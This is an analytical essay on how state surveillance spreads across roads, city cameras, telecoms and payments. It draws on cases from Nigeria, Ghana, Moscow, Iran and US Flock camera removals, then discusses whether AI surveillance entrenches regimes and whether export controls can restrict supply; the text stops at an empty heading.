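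The city dates are the same up to the identify stage because Newham and Birmingham couldn't have matched faces without first recording and analysing video. The telecoms date for enforcement comes from Myanmar after the coup and is certainly too late, since police arrested people based on phone taps long before then. Most of the firm early dates come from Britain and the United States, which publish more of their old police papers than Russia or China do.

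The evidence does not fully support saying that cities and roads lead in identifying people in public, that telecoms lead in state access, or that payments lead in automated analysis.

Surveillance systems began identifying people in public on roads and spread to city squares about two decades later, at first in small trials. Phone networks are also a strong candidate for the first layer. Police need a camera to identify someone standing in a square, but since the 1990s they have been able to use phone records to check whether a particular person was in the district on a given day.

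Telecoms give the state the most direct access to records, but they didn't clearly come first. American banks were reporting large cash transactions to the Treasury two decades before Congress required phone companies to build in access for the police. Those reports covered a small share of payments, whereas an FSB officer using Russia's SORM system can choose any line to intercept.

A plate reader was already turning pictures into text in 1982, before payment systems used automated analysis. Payments come first only if trials are excluded, because Falcon, the banks' fraud system, started one to five years before the City of London's plate readers. FinCEN's system, the first government one in payments, dates from 1993 and may be no older than the City's readers.

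### The order by countries and money

More than 170 countries and territories have a financial intelligence unit in the Egmont Group, and more than 150 countries require SIM registration. The Carnegie index lists facial recognition in 78 countries and city platforms in 64. By these figures, payments and telecoms are ahead at the connect and identify stages, but the first two figures count legal institutions, while Carnegie's count working software. At the analyse stage, the only counts are for cameras, and street cameras are easier to survey than phone taps.

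Spending is no easier to compare. Cities account for about four-fifths of the deals in the largest trade database, but that share may be inflated because its compilers searched for firms that sell facial recognition. A study that looked for several kinds of surveillance in the same countries with the same method would allow a better comparison. The closest is the 2023 study of Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia that Roberts led for the Institute of Development Studies.

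### Five African countries

The researchers sorted contracts into internet interception, mobile interception, social media monitoring, safe cities and biometric identification. They examined more than 2,400 records from public sources such as procurement notices, export licences and company press releases. The safe cities category includes plate readers, and no category covers payments.

| Country | Known spending | Main purchases |
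|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $2.7 billion on all categories, 2013–2022 | All five categories |
| Ghana | $184 million on all categories, or over $250 million on the safe city alone | Safe city, phone spyware |
| Morocco | Over $250 million on safe cities | Phone and internet interception, safe cities |
| Zambia | Over $250 million on safe cities | Safe city |
| Malawi | Comparatively modest | No safe city |

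Nigeria is the best evidence that cities don't always get most of the money. *Nigeria spending billions of dollars on harmful surveillance of citizens* (Institute of Development Studies, 2023) put the country's total surveillance spending at $2.7 billion. The Institute's 2026 study put spending on street cameras with face and plate recognition at $470 million, about a sixth of that. The fraction is rough because the two studies cover different years and may count different things, but the cameras would need to have cost about three times as much to reach half the total.

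It isn't clear how much of Nigeria's other spending was on surveillance in the usual sense. A national identity scheme is expensive, and also helps people open bank accounts and collect benefits. Biometric Update's *Surveillance report opts for vague biometrics fear over specificity* criticised the 2023 study as unclear about which uses of biometrics it meant. If most of that other spending went on identity cards, cities could still lead among systems that watch people.

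In Ghana, the safe city clearly received the most money, although sources disagree on the totals. The Institute of Development Studies' *Ghana’s democracy at risk due to use of surveillance technology* (2023) puts all known contracts at $184 million, most of it for the safe city. In African Liberty's *African Governments Spend Too Much On Surveillance Tech for the Wrong Reasons*, Roberts says the safe city alone cost more than $250 million between 2018 and 2021, for over 8,400 cameras with facial recognition. That would be about $30,000 per camera, within the range that other African governments paid.

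Roberts describes Morocco as an avid buyer of phone and internet interception. The country also spent over $250 million on safe cities, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), so cities might still come first there when measured by spending. Interception equipment costs far less, so low spending on it doesn't mean it is rarely used.

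Malawi turned down the safe-city package that Chinese companies offered. Yet the investigative journalist Gregory Gondwe, whom police arrested in April 2022, says they had been tracking his phone conversations and knew exactly where he was. The Institute knows of no technology that Malawi's police use for this, but suggests that his phone may have helped them, since SIM registration is compulsory in Malawi and linked to the national digital identity. If so, surveillance in Malawi spread through telecoms first, which a count of safe-city projects would not show.

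The study's figure of over $1 billion a year for the five countries is hard to reconstruct. Nigeria's total works out at $270 million a year. Unless there were other contracts, Ghana, Morocco and Zambia would each have had to spend their whole $250 million in a single year to make up the difference.

The sample of countries probably favours cities. The researchers had planned to cover ten, but gave up on Egypt, Ethiopia, Algeria and Tunisia because the work was too dangerous, and a fifth author withdrew for personal reasons. Countries where it is dangerous to ask about surveillance may well be the ones that intercept the most phone calls.

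### Moscow

In Moscow, telecoms came first. The FSB could tap lines through SORM from the 1990s, long before the city's cameras had facial recognition. The dates for the cameras come from the European Court of Human Rights judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which relied partly on the mayor's announcements.

Moscow had installed more than 3,500 cameras by May 2017, and in September of that year more than 3,000 had live facial recognition. The metro got cameras with facial recognition in spring 2018. By September 2020 all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had facial recognition, and by 2022 there were more than 220,000 cameras. The figure of 3,500 may cover only part of the network, since a fifty-fold rise in three years is hard to believe. The mayor described the live system as being tested in 2019, so police may not have relied much on the early cameras.

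Streets came before stations, but only by about half a year. A government decree of April 2017 had already required metro stations in the highest security category to be able to identify wanted people at checkpoints, keep the data for at least 30 days, and give the police and the FSB access.

Nikolay Glukhin's case shows how the police could use this. On 23 August 2019 he rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The next day, police monitoring the internet found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel. The pictures didn't include his name, but within two days the police had his name and home address. They collected footage from stations he had passed through and arrested him in the metro on 30 August. He said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had spotted him. A court fined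 him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not giving notice of a demonstration.

The police used three layers to enforce a minor rule against one man. They learned of the protest from the internet, probably identified him by searching a database of faces, and caught him in a station.

Nobody proved that the police used facial recognition to identify Glukhin. Russian law didn't require them to record its use, and the government neither confirmed nor denied it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that it had happened because the police identified him so fast, offered no other explanation, and cited the metro decree as a legal basis. In July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 plus costs. By then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights, and its government had stopped answering the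 court in March 2022.

The judgment also quotes a report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, on protesters whom police detained after the event rather than on the spot. OVD-Info counted 219 such detentions in 2018, usually one or two people per protest. The practice became common in 2020, and the press widely covered the use of facial recognition after the protests of January 2021. Police took people from workplaces, lecture halls, cafés and trains.

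OVD-Info attributes the rise to facial recognition and better monitoring of social networks. That is plausible, but the 219 cases in 2018, when few cameras matched faces, show that police could already find some protesters afterwards. Police files rarely mention the technology, so the share of detentions that depended on it is unknown.

Payments came last. Since October 2021, metro passengers who link a photograph to a bank card have been able to pay their fare by looking at a camera at the gate. Face matching had already been in use at the same stations for three years. The fare system added clear, named pictures that passengers had supplied themselves. It is unclear whether police can search them.

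### Iran

Iran requires women to cover their hair in public, and it enforced this rule through cars before it used cameras on the street. When a traffic camera catches an unveiled woman in a car, the police text a warning to the car's registered owner. Owners had received these warnings for several years before the police first threatened to take their cars, according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline.

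In April 2023 Iranian police announced a wider campaign using cameras in public places (International IDEA, 2023). Amnesty International cites Iranian officials as saying that police sent almost a million warnings in the two months to 14 June. The Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women* says a million messages were sent over three months. It also reports 2,000 confiscated cars, or one for every 500 messages, and more than 4,000 repeat offenders referred to the courts. Confiscation later became more common. The Alliance of Iranian Women's *With hijab warnings via text, Iran expands digital surveillance on women* (2025) reports that police impound a car for up to four weeks after three warnings and have seized tens of thousands.

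It isn't clear how often software decided that a woman was unveiled. Amnesty International also describes plain-clothes agents who report number plates through a police app called Nazer. Men who had driven alone received warnings about women in their cars, and either a software error or a careless informer could have caused this.

Facial recognition was available by then. Abdelilah and Métézeau's *Eyes of Iran* (2026), an investigation for the journalism group Forbidden Stories, uses leaked contracts to show that the Russian company NtechLab licensed its FindFace software to an Iranian firm in August 2019. A 2021 contract covered live recognition on 200 cameras for about €180,000, or about €900 per camera. Egypt's $10,000 per camera paid for whole systems, not just software.

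Promotional videos from 2021 show the software running at a Tehran metro station. It circles each face and displays an estimated age, gender and emotion, and it can also list the people seen with a particular person. The contracts prove that security agencies could buy the software, but they don't show how often the agencies used it. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian security researcher, assumes that the authorities used it against the mass protests of January 2026, but nobody has been able to verify this.

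In one of the worst cases in the investigation, an ordinary bank camera filmed a man named Mansur handing out protest leaflets. Security forces obtained the footage and traced his 13-year-old daughter, Hasti, to her school. She was seriously injured while they pursued her. Although the camera belonged to a bank, it recorded a person in public rather than a payment, so it worked as part of the city layer.

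Mobile networks became a means of punishment later. The first reports that authorities had cut off the SIM cards of journalists and activists date from October 2024, according to Filterwatch's *Paradigm Shift in the Repression of Women in Iran* (2025). During 2025, more than a fifth of the threats recorded by Miaan's digital security helpdesk involved a suspended SIM card. Nearly 6% of the total involved ordinary citizens who had posted lifestyle content the government disliked. These figures cover only people who sought help, so they don't show how many lines the authorities cut off.

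Some people whose phone lines were suspended had to contact a number on a state-approved messaging app and sign a promise about future posts to get their line back. The suspension also cut them off from banking. A government that controls phone lines can therefore shut someone out of payments without ordering the bank to do so.

Iran also tried to enforce its dress code directly through bank accounts. In March 2024 a newspaper reported that parliament had approved taking dress-code fines from women's accounts without their permission, according to Iran International's *Iran To Deduct Fines From Bank Accounts Of Women Defying Hijab* (2024). Economists objected that people would stop trusting banks, and some feared bank failures, according to IranWire's *Iran's Hijab Bill Triggers Outcry and Bankruptcy Concerns over Dress Code Fines*. A 74-article dress-code law passed that November, but the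 Supreme National Security Council soon had it paused.

Text warnings continued without the law. In spring 2025, women in Isfahan received them after walking in the street, and some messages went to relatives. NIAC's *SMS Hijab Policing Escalates in Iran* quotes the lawyer Hassan Younesi, who argues that only the police can match camera pictures or number plates to phone numbers, and that they must disclose how they share the data.

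By the summer of 2026, after the war with the United States and Israel, the patrols had largely disappeared from city streets and many women in Tehran went out without headscarves, according to RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* The law hadn't changed. *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026) describes authorities who seemed wary of a crackdown on women but were closing cafés, including at least seven in Tehran on one day in July. In December the police chief told women receiving the first motorcycle licences to follow the dress code, according to The National's *Iranian women granted motorcycle licences* (2026). Iran had more equipment for finding unveiled women than in 2023 but apparently used it less on the street, so technical capacity is a poor guide to enforcement.

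### Why the order differs

The best explanation for the early lead of roads is that registers already linked vehicles to people. Britain had a list of vehicle keepers when the first plate readers arrived, and Iran's police could text a car's owner before they could reliably identify a woman on foot. Registers also help with phone surveillance, as SIM registration may have done in Malawi. A chapter on suppliers in *Digital Surveillance in Africa*, edited by Roberts and Mare (2025), describes how governments link biometric identity registers to records from phones, bank accounts and driving licences.

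But having a register doesn't fully explain which layer comes first. Kenya's government already held photographs of its citizens when Nairobi's cameras went live, yet police waited three years for face matching. The two-decade gap between recognizing number plates and recognizing faces probably also has partly technical causes. The register explains even less about payments, where banks knew their customers' names from the start but a card identifies someone only at the till.

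Governments also spread surveillance fastest where the equipment has already been bought for another purpose. Banks bought Falcon to reduce fraud losses, drivers' charges funded London's plate cameras, and Iran's traffic police had cameras before anyone used them to look for headscarves. This explains a lot about who records and connects the data, but less about who identifies people. The Home Office built its 1982 plate reader for the police, Nairobi bought its cameras for the police, and Iran's security agencies bought FindFace through shell companies for their own use.

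A related explanation is that AI spreads first where equipment is already installed, because adding it there is cheaper. Iran's €900 per camera fits this well, as does the spread of facial recognition through Moscow's network. Nairobi doesn't fit, because the city started with almost nothing and could trace cars as soon as its system opened. Telecoms are a bigger problem for this explanation. Phone companies had more records than any city, so AI should have reached them early and widely, yet the public evidence mostly shows simple rules and searches. The explanation may be wrong, or agencies may hide the analysis, as the NSA did with its speech searches.

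A single public buyer seems to affect how fast AI surveillance spreads more than which layer comes first. Moscow's government put facial recognition on all its cameras within about three years, while most police forces in England and Wales still weren't using live facial recognition in March 2026. But Flock built its American network through thousands of separate local contracts, and competing banks with no common buyer pooled their payment data to train Falcon. A state doesn't have to buy telecoms equipment at all if, like Pakistan, it makes interception a condition of an operator's licence.

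Weak legal barriers in public space explain the American pattern well. Police there normally need a court order to tap a phone, but a town can start scanning every passing car once it signs a contract. Canada's appeal court likewise objected when banks had to disclose customers' property without a warrant. The explanation doesn't work for Moscow. The European judges found hardly any limits on facial recognition there, but an FSB officer could also tap a phone without showing the operator a court order. Legal barriers can't determine which layer comes first if they are weak in every layer.

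In Iran, the decisive barrier was political. The government sent camera warnings even though lawyers disputed their legal basis, but it held back from taking fines out of bank accounts even after parliament passed the dress-code law. Economists' fears for the banks may have contributed, but fear of unrest is the likelier reason, because the council paused the whole law and did so shortly after Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad fell in Syria.

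These differences may matter less as governments join the layers. The Edgelands Institute reports that Uganda is combining street cameras, plate readers, biometric data and mobile-money records in the third phase of its smart-city programme. Once one search covers all four, a government can start with whichever record it has.

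## Once installed, does it stay?

A surveillance system can last because its equipment is hard to remove, because police depend on it, or because it helps the government that bought it stay in power. Many American towns have got rid of plate readers since 2025, though often more slowly than they expected. Phone interception and payment monitoring are much harder to undo, because the law requires companies to run them.

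### Contracts, debts and formats

A street camera is easy to take down, but a contract often keeps it in place. Flock rents out its plate readers, so a town can stop using them cheaply, though it doesn't own the cameras. Hays County, Texas, needed to give only 30 days' notice to end its contract, according to Community Impact's *Hays County terminates automatic license plate reader contract* (2025).

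Verona, Wisconsin, voted to stop using its three Flock cameras. 404 Media's *Flock Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment* reports that Flock told city staff not to take them down, and that a Flock employee wasn't sure whether the company could disable them remotely. The city covered the cameras with black rubbish bags until Flock collected them. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that police elsewhere have unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests.

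Governments that buy safe cities on credit still have to repay the loan if they scrap the cameras. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) describes a plan for 12,000 cameras in the Philippines, with a Chinese state bank lending 94% of the cost of about $400 million. In the earlier example of a $250 million loan over 20 years at 2%, a government that scrapped the cameras after five years would still owe about $196 million. It would owe the same if it kept them, so the debt is no economic reason to keep them running. But scrapping them would be politically difficult, because a minister would have to explain 15 more years of payments for cameras the government no longer used.

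Proprietary formats make it costly to change supplier, but not to stop using the system. Many cameras can send video to other companies' software through a common standard called ONVIF. Face templates, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent faces, are harder to transfer because each product generates them differently. A police force can run its original photographs through the new software, but if it kept only the templates, it may have to collect photographs again.

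In telecoms, the ability to intercept can remain after every machine is replaced. Congress has provided about $5 billion to help American phone companies replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the 1994 interception law applies to the new equipment too. Some networks also contain tools that could be used for censorship but are not known to have been. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) cites research that found Huawei devices capable of deep packet inspection in 72 countries, and evidence that they were used for censorship in at least 18. Operators in the other 54 may only be managing traffic, but their governments could start filtering without buying much new hardware.

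Banks can't simply stop monitoring payments either. International standards require them to keep transaction records for at least five years, and a bank that switched off its monitoring would risk being fined or losing its licence.

### Habits and stored data

A surveillance system gets harder to remove once police have organised their work around it, because a force that has replaced patrol officers with analysts can't quickly go back. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs.

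New uses also mean that more people would miss the system if it were removed. Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding* reports that logs in Cleveland showed 160 immigration-related searches in about a month, although officials had assured residents that safeguards prevented them. Sometimes nobody in the town chose the new use. Berkeley's police oversight board (City of Berkeley, 2026) describes how police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had turned on nationwide access without telling them, which let federal agencies, including the Air Force, search the town's plate records. Flock had also enabled statewide searches on 29 of the 30 cameras.

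Stored data can outlast the cameras. If Britain switched off all its plate readers, police could still search about 36 billion stored reads, and the newest would be kept for a year. Under Flock's new default retention period, all the records would be deleted within a week.

Even then, the company may keep some data. Berkeley's board warned that Flock's contract gives the company a permanent right to retain anonymised data derived from the city's records. Records of individual trips might reveal people's movements, though daily counts of cars on each road would not. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users, the computer scientist Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of people.

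Telecoms and payment companies would keep most of their records for their own business even if police lost interest in them. So if a law ends police access to those records, a later law can quickly restore it.

### What American towns removed

The campaign group Secure Justice has counted 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). That is a sharp rise from February, when Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 30 since the start of 2025. But Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies at the time, so the 214 are only about 4% of its customers. This comparison is rough, because one county may contain several agencies.

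Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also counts terminations before the cameras are removed, because it uses the date of a vote or announcement, and it includes suspensions. Fox 4's *Hood County discontinues use of Flock cameras amid national privacy debate* reports that Hood County, Texas, voted in April to end its contract, and that a constable later posted pictures of the county's three cameras being covered and disconnected.

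Tempe, Arizona, made one of the more complete breaks with Flock. It switched off all 33 of its license plate readers and said it would not hire another company to replace them, according to Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*. Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's Flock contract in May 2025, but the mayor's administration extended it anyway, SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras* reports. Denver later replaced Flock with a rival, Axon, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

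KUT (2026) found that drivers in Austin still pass Flock cameras at shopping malls, big-box stores and housing estates, even though the city ended its contract. *Flock cameras face growing backlash across Texas counties* reports that some Texas officials said many contracts were outside their control. One reason is that several levels of government had been paying. The Texas Tribune found that a state authority had helped install at least 3,200 of the cameras since 2023, with money from a $1 charge on car insurance policies. Governor Greg Abbott halted state funding in August 2026, but that didn't remove the cameras already in place.

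Florida's transport department barred all plate readers, not just Flock's, from state highways that month, and several sheriffs then stopped using Flock on other roads too, according to Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. Los Angeles police declined to renew their Flock contract because of a dispute over who owned the data. They were still negotiating with the company in September, so the cameras could return on better terms.

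The complaints behind these decisions concerned police misuse and false alerts as well as immigration and abortion searches. More than 50 officers have faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing plate readers, in some cases to follow former partners, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by Fortune (2026). Over two months, police in Los Angeles investigated 161 car owners after Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen.

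Removing the cameras may also increase vehicle theft. If the study that linked fixed readers to an 11% fall in vehicle theft is right and the effect reverses, a town with 200 thefts a year could expect about 25 more. A town that removes its readers should probably monitor thefts afterward.

### Bans, repeals and refusals

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen other American cities and counties followed. Some bans didn't last. Virginia largely barred local police from using the technology in 2021 but allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 but let police use it for violent crimes from 2022, amid a rise in murders. Both places had kept their ordinary cameras, so repeal could restore facial recognition without installing anything new in the streets.

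City restrictions on facial recognition also didn't always stop police from using it through others. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had got round their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches. A year later, it reported that a private camera network had been sending New Orleans officers live facial recognition alerts, which the city's rules didn't permit even after being relaxed. By then the police chief had paused the alerts.

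In Belgrade, campaigners kept the police from getting clear legal authority for biometric surveillance in public, but the facial recognition cameras remained. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) described Huawei technicians working with Serbian security forces to install them. In 2021, Serbia's government withdrew a draft law that would have permitted such surveillance, and in 2022 it withdrew a second attempt. Outsiders have no good way to check which functions police have turned on.

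Malawi refused a safe city system before signing a contract or building a command centre, so it had nothing to remove and its police had not grown used to it. But compulsory SIM registration gave the state another way to find people, as the arrest of the journalist Gregory Gondwe suggests.

Authoritarian governments sometimes remove systems too. On 13 December 2022, within weeks of protests against pandemic restrictions, China shut down the national travel-tracking code that had controlled where people could go. The phone companies said they would delete its data. But real-name tickets and phone registration remained, so the government could presumably build a replacement quickly.

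| Place | What the authorities removed or prevented | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Use of all 33 plate readers | Other agencies' and private cameras, if any |
| Denver | One supplier | Plate reading |
| Austin | The city's contract | Private Flock cameras |
| Florida | Plate readers on state highways | Readers on many local roads |
| San Francisco | The police's own face searches | Cameras, and searches by other forces |
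| Belgrade | Explicit legal authority for biometric surveillance | Cameras |
| Malawi | The purchase of a safe city | Phone records tied to names |
| China | The national travel code | Registers of tickets and phones |

Nobody has systematically collected reversals outside the United States, and news reports probably favour the dramatic ones. The American cases suggest that systems are easier to remove when the cameras are visible, the contracts are short, and residents can vote out the council that signed them. An FSB terminal connected to a Russian phone company is hidden from the public, doesn't depend on a short contract, and isn't controlled by a council that residents can vote out.

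### Does surveillance keep governments in power?

Greitens wrote in 2020 that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms outside China was "thin to nonexistent". The best evidence from inside China is the paper *AI-tocracy*. Beraja and colleagues collected 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They picked out the contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial recognition firms.

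When a prefecture, an area usually centred on one city, had one standard deviation more unrest, its security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced protest, because places that expect trouble buy more. To get round this, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what police have bought. A selection algorithm chose from 18 weather measures, such as thunder and visibility, and combined them with whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. The result was a prediction of how much unrest a prefecture's weather would bring. The researchers then tested whether the same weather brought less unrest where police had more AI:

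unrest = β₁·AI + β₂·weather + β₃·(weather × AI) + controls

"AI" is the facial recognition that police had bought by the end of the previous quarter, and "weather" is the predicted unrest. In the simplest version, β₂ is 0.92 and β₃ is −0.23. In a prefecture with average AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, it raises unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. Having more of both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of weather on unrest by more than half, but cameras alone made no clear difference, which fits the idea that identifying protesters matters more than filming them.

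The estimate is uncertain despite the large dataset. In the simplest version, β₃ is slightly less than twice its standard error, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. It is significant only in the versions that also control for population. As a check, the researchers looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, and found no significant effect. But the two estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could be due to chance.

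Reliance on news coverage is another weakness. If police forces that buy AI also become better at keeping protests out of the news, reported unrest would fall even if real unrest didn't. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and that they found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of events. Less unrest in one prefecture for one quarter also doesn't show that a regime will last, and the researchers say they don't interpret their results as showing that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

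Police purchases also strengthened the suppliers. Firms that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, a rise of 49%, and many of these were for commercial customers. The firms' chance of starting to export roughly tripled.

Surveillance could also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that a dictator doesn't know who the opponents are. Suppose 10,000 of a region's million inhabitants would join an uprising. Giving everyone benefits worth $50 a year would cost $50 million, most of it spent on people who pose no threat. If software identified the 10,000, watching or detaining them at $1,000 each per year would cost $10 million. Xu therefore predicts more targeted repression and fewer broad benefits as surveillance improves.

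To test this, Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance at different times. After adopting it, counties spent more on security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. The design can't fully rule out that counties adopted surveillance when they were already planning a crackdown. According to Rutgers (2022), which hosted a talk on the work, Xu later found in experiments on Chinese citizens' attitudes that digital surveillance deterred political participation, and argued that such surveillance can expand without much resistance because it is unintrusive.

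The evidence from other countries has improved since Greitens wrote. Carter and Carter studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used countries without such projects to estimate how much digital repression each recipient would have had without Huawei's, and compared that estimate with experts' ratings of the recipient's actual digital repression.

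After a transfer, internet filtering in autocracies rose by 13% to 22% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, depending on the minimum transfer size. Internet shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for online posts also increased. These effects held steady or grew after the first year or two and were still visible a decade later. This is the best evidence so far that imported equipment can have lasting political effects.

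Carter and Carter report no clear effect in democracies. This finding is more convincing for arrests and shutdowns, where the estimates are slightly negative, than for social media monitoring. For monitoring, the estimate for the widest set of transfers is about three-quarters of the estimate for autocracies, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* adds that democracies with weakened institutions, such as India, seem more likely to monitor media or impose shutdowns.

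This result isn't conclusive evidence about AI surveillance. About 90% of the projects by value were in communications, so the study mostly measures the effects of telecoms equipment installed before 2018, much of which contained little AI. The outcome also depends on ratings by experts, who may rate a government as more repressive partly because they have heard about its deal with Huawei. There is still little evidence on AI cameras outside China. Beraja and colleagues found a decline in elections among importers of Chinese systems, though not in mature democracies, and the decline may have had other causes.

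### Could automated repression last indefinitely?

Some writers on AI governance fear that AI could make repression last for generations. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that better surveillance technology could help a totalitarian regime survive. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar stress that AI could free leaders from needing human cooperation.

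In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers, together one for every 60 inhabitants. Any of them could shirk, leak or change sides. If software did their work, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order. Regimes often fall when soldiers won't shoot or officials desert, so replacing those people could remove a common way that dictatorships end.

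For this to work, software has to watch people, replace those who judge and punish them, keep working for decades, and stay under the control of a group that doesn't split. The case for the first condition is the strongest, since software can already search more footage than any police force could hire people to view.

Punishment is a harder case. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but its information didn't make anyone willing to fire on the crowd. Better cameras wouldn't have changed that, but they might have kept the crowd from forming if police had picked up the organisers one by one in the months before.

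The argument is more persuasive for tickets, phones and bank accounts, where software or a few officials can punish people without sending anyone into the street. Chinese booking systems blocked millions of journeys a year. A government could probably impose such penalties on much of the population with a small staff, but it would still need police to deal with people with nothing left to lose.

Even in China, people do much of the surveillance work. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes digital technology merging with grassroots organisations rather than replacing them. Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition needed fewer patrol officers but relatively more desk staff, and an analyst can leak a file as easily as an informer could.

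These people also have their own aims. Henan officials turned bank depositors' health codes red, and American officers tracked former partners. The owners of the surveillance systems later disavowed both uses. Automation may give each remaining insider more power to abuse.

Opponents can attack the records that surveillance systems hold. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, broke into government systems and took passport data and recordings of intercepted calls, which helped them identify members of the security forces. A database that covers every citizen can expose the government's own agents if someone breaks into it. Hackers have also stolen passwords and data from at least 35 Flock customer accounts, according to a security firm cited by Common Dreams.

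Surveillance systems also break down, as Nairobi's cameras did on the night the election official Chris Msando was murdered. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of breaking rules. Some people avoid surveillance with VPNs, borrowed phones or covered faces.

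Some of these objections may not last. The American think tank CNAS (2023) called many of China's surveillance systems fragmented and imperfect, but noted that the country's early internet controls had been imperfect too. Better AI could reduce false matches, detect broken cameras and link records now held in separate offices. Governments could also use it to monitor the officials who run the system.

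Automation would do less to prevent power struggles among leaders. When a dictator dies, several people may compete for control of the same system. Automation might give the winner unusual power, but it could also make the contest more violent, because the losers would be unable to hide.

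## Can the supply of equipment, money and software be restricted?

Malawi turned down a safe city, but many other governments want one. Outsiders who object can only try to withhold something the buyer needs, such as cameras, a loan, software or an AI model. Since 2019, buyers have usually responded by finding another supplier.

### Four tests for a choke point

Restricting supply works best at a step in the supply chain that few suppliers control, where buyers have few substitutes and a regulator can see the transaction and act before anyone installs the system. Buyers may have substitutes even when there are few suppliers. For example, only a few companies design the most powerful AI chips, but a police force may be able to use a weaker chip instead.

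Simple arithmetic shows why substitutes matter so much:

share of deals prevented = c × (1 − r)

Here c is the share of deals that the restricting country's firms supply, and r is the share of buyers in those deals who find a replacement. American firms made 215 of the 1,636 deals in the trade database that Beraja and colleagues compiled, so c is about 13% for the United States. If the United States banned all these exports and nine in ten buyers found a replacement, the ban would prevent 1.3% of the deals, or about 20.

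The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Supply step | Few suppliers? | Few substitutes? | Visible to a regulator? | Chance to act before installation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and their chips | No | No | At customs | Yes |
| Advanced data-centre chips | Yes | No, for most camera analysis | Partly | Yes |
| Export-bank loans | Yes | Some | To the lender and the borrower's finance ministry | Yes |
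| Software licences and updates | One per system | Some | Mainly to the vendor | Yes, and again at each update |
| AI models on the supplier's servers | Yes, for the best models | Some | To the supplier | Yes, and during use |
| Downloaded AI models | No | No | Hardly | Only before release |

### Blacklisting the camera makers

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The organisations included Hikvision, Dahua, the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with goods and software that fall under American export rules. But the list doesn't restrict what Hikvision sells, so a police force in Africa could keep ordering its cameras.

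Hikvision's revenue rose 60%, from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024, and about a third of the 2024 total came from abroad. Its net profit fell from 16.8 billion yuan in 2021 to 12 billion in 2024, though weak public budgets in China probably explain much of that. The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that Hikvision had ended several contracts in Xinjiang. The blacklisting may well have contributed to that decision, but police there had already been using the systems for years.

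Camera makers coped with losing American chips because cameras use simple ones. In 2020, the United States hit the industry indirectly with a harsher rule, which barred foreign factories that use American tools from making chips for Huawei. Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, had been the leading supplier of chips for security cameras. The rule badly damaged HiSilicon, but camera production continued, and other Chinese and Taiwanese designers took over much of its market within a few years.

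### Bans on buying and importing

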